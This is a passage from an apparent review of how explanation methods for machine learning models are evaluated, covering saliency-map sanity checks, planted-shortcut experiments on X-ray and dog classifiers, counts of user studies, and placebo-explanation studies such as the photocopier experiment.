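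Lipton concludes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say which kind of interpretability they mean, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it. If the purpose is to expose arbitrary models, the evidence should be how often people using the explanation correctly identify arbitrary models and how often they wrongly flag sensible ones.

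### Three levels of evaluation

In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or part of it. To test an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, researchers have doctors use it in diagnosis and check whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures the claimed benefit directly. It also takes the most effort, because it needs experts' time and careful design.

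In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the real task. Participants cost less and are easier to find, so studies can be larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), and saying what would have to change in an input to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). The term "counterfactual simulation" now also covers predicting the output for a changed input. Choosing the better explanation measures plausibility, whereas answers to the two simulation tasks can be checked against what the model does.

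*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed score, or functional metric, instead of human participants. The score might be the number of features in an explanation, or how much the model's output changes when someone deletes the highlighted features. This is cheap and needs no ethics approval, but researchers have to show that the score represents something users need.

A good result from a simpler evaluation therefore supports a claim at a more demanding level only if evidence connects the two. If experiments have shown that people can follow decision trees of a certain size, a researcher who makes such trees more accurate can reasonably report the improvement without testing people again. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept functional metrics for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A good score for an immature method is a reason to test it with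 people, but not yet evidence that it helps them. Likewise, a result from lay people on a simplified task applies to experts only if the task kept whatever makes the real one difficult.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a way to find out what simpler tests must share with real tasks. They would build a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a score in each cell for how well the method helped. Software could then look for a few hidden factors behind the scores, much as a film recommender does with ratings, and use them to predict the empty cells. They guess that these factors include the time available, the user's expertise, and the number of separate pieces in an explanation. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an application-grounded study, and even 20 tasks and 20 methods make 400 cells. Until researchers know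 how simpler tests relate to real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim advise them to match the evaluation to the claim.

### Testing a saliency map for X-rays

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate patients' ages from hand X-rays and wants to know whether saliency maps would help its radiologists notice if the network relied on a hospital tag.

The least expensive tests can be run without radiologists. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) catalogues more than two dozen functional metrics, and three of them fit this case well.

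- The researcher replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network had learned. (If it changes, it may still be unfaithful.)
- The researcher deletes patches of the X-ray, starting with those the map marks as most important. The network's estimate should change faster than when the patches go in random order.
- The researcher trains a network on X-rays in which a planted tag gives away the age. If near-perfect accuracy confirms that the network learned to use the tag, the map should highlight it.

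Another common check compares the map with the regions that radiologists consider relevant. Using it for this purpose would be a mistake, because it measures plausibility. If the network relied on the tag, a faithful map would score badly.

A human-grounded test could use lay people, who can't estimate age from bones but can see whether a highlight falls on a bone or a tag. The researcher tells them which parts of the image matter, shows them several networks, half of which rely on the tag, and asks which ones they distrust. One group sees real maps, another sees random maps, and a third sees only the X-rays and predictions. Comparing hits and false alarms across the groups shows whether the real maps helped. The results are informative about radiologists if the hard part of their job is spotting a misplaced highlight, but much less so if it is judging whether the network used the right area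 of bone.

In the application-grounded test, radiologists estimate ages in their normal work with the network's help, and a random half of the cases come with a map. The researcher measures errors in the final estimates and how often radiologists overrule the network when it is wrong. If the tag causes the network to make an error in one case out of 50, a study that needs 200 such cases requires 10,000 readings. At two minutes each, they would take radiologists about 333 hours. The researcher could include a higher share of these cases to save time, but radiologists who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

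A saliency map could pass every functional test and still fail to help people, for instance because busy radiologists don't look at it. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that saliency maps sometimes improved performance but quite often had no effect or even made it worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks focused on the image, such as estimating age, than in tasks focused on the AI.

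### Explanations that persuade

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warns that testing explanations on people carries its own risk. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it is made less faithful to suit the user. People tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well by matching them, even if that makes it less faithful to the model. Publication makes this worse, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best. A whole field could come to favour persuasive explanations without anyone intending it.

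Lipton had similarly warned that developers who try to satisfy users' subjective demands may produce misleading but plausible explanations. He compared this to college admissions, where officials may cite "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that reflect racial discrimination.

By Herman's definition, even LIME's limit of K components is a persuasive feature, since it makes explanations shorter for the reader's benefit. Herman doesn't want to ban such features, and instead suggests producing the explanation in two steps. The developer first makes the most faithful version possible, say a decision tree 40 levels deep, and checks it with functional metrics. The developer then cuts it to ten levels for human readers, so that anyone can measure how much faithfulness the cut cost. Herman's other suggestion is to put the user's expectations into the formula that generates the explanation,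 as the term

C · Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))².

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the output the user expects for case i, ŷ_expl(xᵢ) is the output the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation's. Making this term smaller pulls the explanation towards what the user already believes, but the formula makes that pull explicit, so developers can control it. Herman admits that any expectation missing from the formula would still cause bias and that collecting users' knowledge is expensive.

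Herman offers no experiment, and the argument is much stronger against ratings and choices between explanations than against forward simulation. In forward simulation, an explanation that confirms a false expectation should lead people to predict the wrong output and so lower their score.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

In 2017, the year of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Miller and colleagues looked through 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found no empirical testing in any of them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) describe that scan and report a far larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the most recent count in *Position: Explainability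 Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. The results of these papers and of the review by Nauta and colleagues differ widely.

| Count | Papers | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing an explanation method at 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 238 papers on explaining trial-and-error learners | 23% |
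| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers from a decade of the Scopus database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |

The 0.7% figure is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". Their list didn't include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" would not have matched. They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128 had tested explanations on people. They divided 128 by the full set of 18,254 papers, which assumes that none of the 18,001 papers they hadn't read had tested explanations on people.

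Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) found 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues did. The two searches may have covered different sources and years, but the gap suggests that Suh and colleagues missed many such papers. The 18,254 papers are also a broad group, and many may not have proposed an explanation method.

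Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% is more informative about new methods, because they examined the papers individually. Only 23% of those user studies involved domain experts, so about 5% of the methods had an application-grounded test. Over the whole period, 58% of the papers included some quantitative evaluation. That share rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. A third of the papers offered only a few examples that looked good. The quantitative evaluations did not always measure faithfulness. Papers that quantified a single property often chose plausibility, which the review calls coherence.

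The drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that user studies became rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered fewer conferences, and almost a fifth of their papers were on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that human evaluation is less common in that field, partly because the explanations are meant to help experts with debugging. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify the papers using 20 yes-or-no questions. They agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked, but that is barely one answer per question, so the error in the 11% figure is essentially unknown.

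Still, user studies are a minority in all four counts, and many of them are weak. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, and comparisons with a baseline or with placebo explanations. In most, the participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and real work. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some studies simply asked participants whether the explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one.

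In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026), Stefanowski still described human evaluation as underused. He cites a finding that 97% of the papers in one review presented explanations as serving users, though most had not tested this in a user study. He also reports that 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on evaluating explanation methods, but this figure doesn't measure how many tested explanations on people.

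Practitioners seem to rely on their own impressions too. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

### The case against requiring user studies

Few people object to user studies in general, but they disagree about whether every new method needs one. The most obvious objection is the effort involved. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes real-world evaluation as important but hard, based on user studies that took a long time to run. A small change of settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Nauta and colleagues also report a worry that testing too early can end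 work on a promising idea.

Suh and colleagues answer that no drug company would skip clinical trials just because it was confident in the biology. Drug companies also do a great deal of laboratory work before they give anything to patients, so the analogy supports evaluating a method with functional metrics at first, then testing it on people before anyone relies on it.

Another objection is that we learn little from user studies even when researchers run them. Experts are hard to recruit, and Suh and colleagues found papers that used only two or three. Results can depend on the interface as much as on the explanation. Stefanowski describes a master's student's survey that asked 148 people to choose the best saliency maps of animals from three methods. In pilot tests, the methods' different graphical styles confused people, so the student redrew all the maps in one style. *A Comprehensive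 Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, and attributed this mainly to the variety of methods.

These are good reasons not to generalise from a single study, but weaker reasons to prefer functional metrics, which have similar problems. Suh and colleagues point out that researchers measure accuracy on standard datasets even though these also contain human biases and may not match the intended use. The number of functional metrics also tends to grow. Nauta and colleagues recommend using several at once, to cover as many properties as possible. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* complains that evaluation has turned into testing explanations against every criterion that leaves out the user's task. Better scores also don't always help users.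 In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, people understood a simulated AI no better with explanations that were 70% correct than with ones that were 55% correct.

The most serious objection is that explanations can fool participants. In the experiments behind *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. People's expectations may contribute to this. In Stefanowski's animal survey, people's favourite maps correlated with the features they had said they expected, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. Their votes, like those in the Grad-CAM++ study, measured only plausibility. People may also reject a faithful map because it shows a bad model's bad reasons.

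Developers need to know whether their method's explanations fool people, and functional metrics cannot measure this. Studies should therefore give participants tasks with right answers instead of asking for their opinions, and should use better comparison groups. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation makes users more satisfied. They recommend placebo explanations as the baseline.

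Some work needs no user study. Suh and colleagues make an exception for scientists who use explanations to discover a principle that other experts can check directly, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help users. Both positions are close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to match the evaluation to the claim. Functional metrics can support a claim that a map is faithful, provided they really measure faithfulness, but a claim that the map will help radiologists notice a faulty network needs evidence from people.

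## Testing explanations on models made arbitrary on purpose

Two of the functional tests for the hospital's X-ray maps require researchers to spoil a network on purpose, either by randomising its learned numbers or by training it to rely on a planted tag. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what networks had learned and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In the later experiments with the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts and showed the explanations to 200 people.

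### Randomising what a network has learned

In the 2018 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights (its learned numbers) with random ones in stages, from the output down to the layers nearest the image. They drew a new map after each stage. Randomising all the weights in Google's Inception v3 network took 17 stages. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks that sorted handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

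They compared the maps before and after with three kinds of measure.

- Spearman rank correlation shows how far two maps agree on the order of the pixels, from most to least important. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculated it with the scores' plus and minus signs and again without them.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness and pattern of two images patch by patch.
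- The third measure correlates the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

The two methods that passed were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how fast the network's output changes as that pixel changes. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

Those two failures matter for the Grad-CAM trust study, in which workers judged AlexNet and VGG-16 from maps made with these methods. If the maps reflected so little of what the networks had learned, the workers probably preferred VGG-16 for some other reason. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can depend on a network's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged, even when it doesn't depend on the weights. The workers may therefore have been responding to differences between the two networks' architectures.

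Two other methods gave mixed results. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by how much the pixel differs from blank. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in stages, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps after several stages. Rank correlation with the original maps also showed this similarity when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

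An invented image of four pixels, two of them black, shows how this can happen.

| Pixel brightness | Gradient, trained network | Gradient, random network | Gradient × input, trained | Gradient × input, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The two columns of gradients have a rank correlation of 0, while the two columns of products have a correlation of 0.33 with signs and 1 without them. Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to score high, so the map mostly reproduces the image. A map drawn without signs could therefore look nearly the same for a network that has learned nothing.

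Adebayo and colleagues also broke the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels at random. They then trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's map of a handwritten zero changed too, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence. The digit also remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake for legitimate explanations. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that looks the same as it did with the true diagnoses never explained how the scans relate to them.

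### Why an edge detector looks right

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles the maps from Guided Backpropagation. Edges outline the object, which is what the viewer thinks the network should be using, so the viewer takes the outline as confirmation that it does. Such a map is highly plausible, but it would look the same for a sensible network and an arbitrary one.

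Adebayo and colleagues show with a tiny network how edges can get into a map without any learning. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights across a grey image, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. Its gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ,

where k and l run from −1 to 1, the w's are the filter's weights, and each a is 1 if the filter's response at that position is positive and 0 if not. In a uniform area such as clear sky, all the a's are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient there stands out. This happens with random filter weights as well.

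### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map could reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. Similarity between the two maps would then not be evidence for or against the explanation method. Photographs with one object in the middle may have the same problem.

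They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks. Its maps and the plain gradient's both differed visibly from those of random networks.

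This evidence is mostly example images, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't show that the method is sensitive enough on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld instead conclude that a test both methods can pass is too weak to choose between them.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from conflicting test results. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on a version of the deletion test that blurs patches instead of removing them, but it does much worse when the weights are randomised. They offer two reasons for the conflict.

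One is that noise earns a good score. SSIM multiplies several terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the term is close to zero. A method that produced new random noise each time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks do resemble random noise, which may explain part of their good result.

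The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs still correlated strongly with the originals. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all, not to rank methods whose maps do.

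The point about the upper layers cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's map stayed the same in 2018 even when every layer was random. Both results for this method may still be correct. In a photograph of a single object, the network's evidence often lies along the outline, so blurring the outline will hurt the prediction whether or not the map depended on the network. But a user who wants to catch an arbitrary model needs a map that changes when the evidence lies somewhere else.

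Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. The second measures whether a map becomes more disordered once the whole network is random, which avoids comparing two maps. No method performed best on all their tasks.

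Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) extends the test to vision transformers, a newer type of network. Randomising the weights changed the maps moderately to strongly, but scrambling the image's pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly, so a map can evidently depend on the weights and still reflect little of what is in the picture.

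### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

A method that passes the randomisation test might still not reveal a particular fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, therefore gave networks specific faults. To create one fault, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could label pictures of empty sky as "bird" and empty forest as "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

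They then tested 15 attribution methods by comparing each method's map with an ideal one that highlights only the background. SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.1 for the other two. The researchers put more weight on a second comparison, in which scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. But for this comparison they adjusted the ideal map using each method's own map of the empty background, which made high scores easier to get.

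Other faults were harder to see in the maps. When the researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels.

In one study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and a saliency map for each, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives median ratings.

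| Type of map | Sensible network | Network relying on backgrounds | Network trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. According to the abstract, participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. That claim fits the network with wrong labels, which participants overwhelmingly rejected because its predictions were visibly wrong. It seems too harsh for the network that relied on backgrounds. With two of the three types of map, that network's median rating was two points below the sensible network's, and most participants said their reason was that the map did not highlight what they expected. Still, ratings varied widely, and some participants recommended the network. The study also had no group without maps, so the pictures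 and predictions alone may have caused some of the drop.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers in 2020 knew which background to look for, but a user with a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues examined the user's situation in 2022. They trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or name dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, such as children before puberty.

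They first had to make sure that a network really used the planted signal. For this they defined a spurious score. If f(x) is the network's answer for image x, and j is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

SC = P( f(x with the signal added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to class j, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the network then assigned to j. If adding the tag changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 out of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. These thresholds leave out networks that rely on a signal only partly, which may be common in practice and are probably harder to catch.

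With both kinds of network available, they used three measures.

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and the normal network's maps of images without the signal. This represents a user who doesn't know about the signal and has no examples of it. High similarity is bad, because nothing in the map would give the fault away.
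- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of images containing the signal. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal network will look as if it relied on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the spurious one.

The researchers again used SSIM to measure similarity between saliency maps. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The known-signal measure and the variant of the false-alarm measure use the same ideal map, so their results can be compared. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the network that relied on the tag and the second is for the network that ignored it.

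| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are nearly as high as the first, so high first numbers don't show that the maps reveal whether a network uses the tag. For gradient maps of dogs, the maps from the network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map better. A tag is a small bright object with sharp edges, and these methods tend to highlight it whether or not the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, has the highest first numbers in every task and also the highest second numbers.

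The blur was much harder to detect. On the known-signal measure, no method scored above 0.35 in any task, so the maps hardly showed the blur even to someone looking for it.

Results for users who don't know the signal are harder to interpret. With the tag, the cause-for-concern measure was between 0.64 and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods, so the other methods' maps did differ between the two networks. That difference may not warn a user, who normally sees one map from one network and has no normal network to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random starting values might also produce different maps, and the results tables don't include that comparison.

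Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanations that are not saliency maps. One was concept activation, in which the user collects example images of a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". A method called TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these images from others, then measures how strongly the score for a class responds to moving in that direction. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV distinguished spurious networks from normal ones and didn't raise false alarms about normal ones. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the bones of the hand, the results for the two networks did not differ significantly, so they did not reveal a hidden tag.

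The other explanation, training point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. If a network relied on the tag, the top of the list for a tagged test image contained more tagged images. But the user has to pick a tagged test image and notice what the listed images have in common. A common check for such lists is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. Spurious networks did better on this check than normal ones, so a user who relied on it would have found the spurious networks more reassuring.

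### What 200 people made of the explanations

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions of dog-breed networks along with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend each network for deployment, on the same five-point scale as in 2020. These are the median ratings.

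| Explanation | Not told: normal network | Not told: spurious network | Told: normal network | Told: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation helped people who had not been told about the signals, because none led them to reject the spurious network conclusively. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it. The researchers say TCAV helped only when the signal was visible, but the medians don't separate the tag, the stripe and the blur.

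The ratings support explanations somewhat more than this conclusion suggests. Uninformed people rated the spurious network 3 with any of the three types of explanation and 4 without one, and the paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the normal network higher than the spurious one, while those without explanations did not. Those shown training images rated both networks 3, so the images seem to have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the networks apart.

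The same comparison makes TCAV's advantage among informed people look smaller. The TCAV and SmoothGrad groups both rated the normal network one point above the spurious one. The TCAV group gave both networks lower ratings. In signal detection terms, this could reflect a stricter criterion rather than better sensitivity, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Informed people without explanations rated the spurious network higher than the normal one, which may be chance.

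A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose reviewers gave it would not know whether to deploy the network. Even on the more favorable interpretation, then, the explanations did little to protect anyone from a fault they hadn't been told about.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

Explanations have sometimes revealed faults that nobody planted, as Grad-CAM's inventors found with their network for doctors and nurses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) searched more systematically in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers examined models for image recognition and arcade games and found strategies that ranged from "naive and short-sighted" to well informed. Standard performance scores could not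 always distinguish these strategies.

Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, works on many saliency maps at once. A computer groups maps that look alike, and a person inspects the groups. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* explains that this reveals patterns across a whole dataset, including shortcuts. If a shortcut is present in 2% of the images, someone who looks at four random maps has about an 8% chance of seeing it. A thousand maps would contain about 20 examples, and if they all highlight the same corner, they may form a group of their own. The person then only has to check what is in that corner, without having thought of tags beforehand.

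The specialists in the successful search were looking for odd behaviour and had help choosing what to examine, while participants in the 200-person study had to judge a network's reliability from the examples in front of them. The specialists' success is harder to measure, though, because researchers who search existing models can report the shortcuts they find but can't count the ones they miss. The planted-shortcut experiments show what some of the misses might be. Grouping maps would probably not reveal the blur, since the maps barely showed it, and a group of maps that highlight a tag might come from a network that ignores tags.

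Finding concepts automatically does not remove these limits. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so that users don't have to think of the concepts themselves. ACE isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Explanations worked best in these experiments when someone already suspected the right signal, which is when people need them least. Anyone who suspects a hospital tag can paste it onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many answers change, which is how the researchers calculated the spurious score. That test needs no saliency map, and it works just as well for a blur. An explanation is more valuable if it gives someone the idea of testing for the tag. If the highlight turns out to be a false alarm, that person has lost only the time it took to run the test.

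## Testing users with random and meaningless explanations

Researchers can also keep the model the same and remove the information from its explanation. Some replace the explanation's scores with random numbers. Others use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the prediction. If people react to these versions just as they do to the real explanation, they can't be reacting to the information it contains.

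### The photocopier study

Placebo explanations come from social psychology. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested their suspicion that people often respond to the form of a request and ignore its content. In a university library in New York, an experimenter waited until someone was about to use the copying machine, then asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some also heard a placebo reason ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

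| | No reason | Placebo reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a favour when given a reason. When the favour was large, people had cause to think, and the empty reason stopped working.

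Retellings of the study tend to leave out the large favours. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the placebo worked less well than the real reason over all 120 people, who agreed 37.5% of the time with no reason, 50% with the placebo and 62.5% with the real reason. The evidence for small favours is also weak, since 14 of 15 people agreed with the placebo and nine of 15 with no reason. Gelman calculates a difference of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the placebo works better for small favours than for large ones is even weaker, because that estimate is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

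In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated the experiment with different reasons. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. People who responded only to the form of a reason would have treated the two alike. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result, although the wording was not identical. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman remarks that this is a much weaker claim than the one usually drawn from the original study.

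In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested meaningless "placebo" explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the placebos raised people's trust about as much as real explanations did, but the study was small. Later results vary. The same paper cites one study in which placebos made people much more likely to agree with a classifier, and another in which they raised trust only if they seemed to come from a human.

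### Choosing between two price models

LIME's inventors asked people to choose the better of two newsgroup classifiers, and every group saw explanations from a real method. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a similar test but added a group that saw random explanations.

Their 796 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each made ten choices between two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better, so it was the right choice. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of how much features such as the number of bedrooms mattered. Depending on the group, the charts came from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge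 and lasso), or from a random number generator.

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction and a baseline prediction and divides it among the input's features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. In symbols, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

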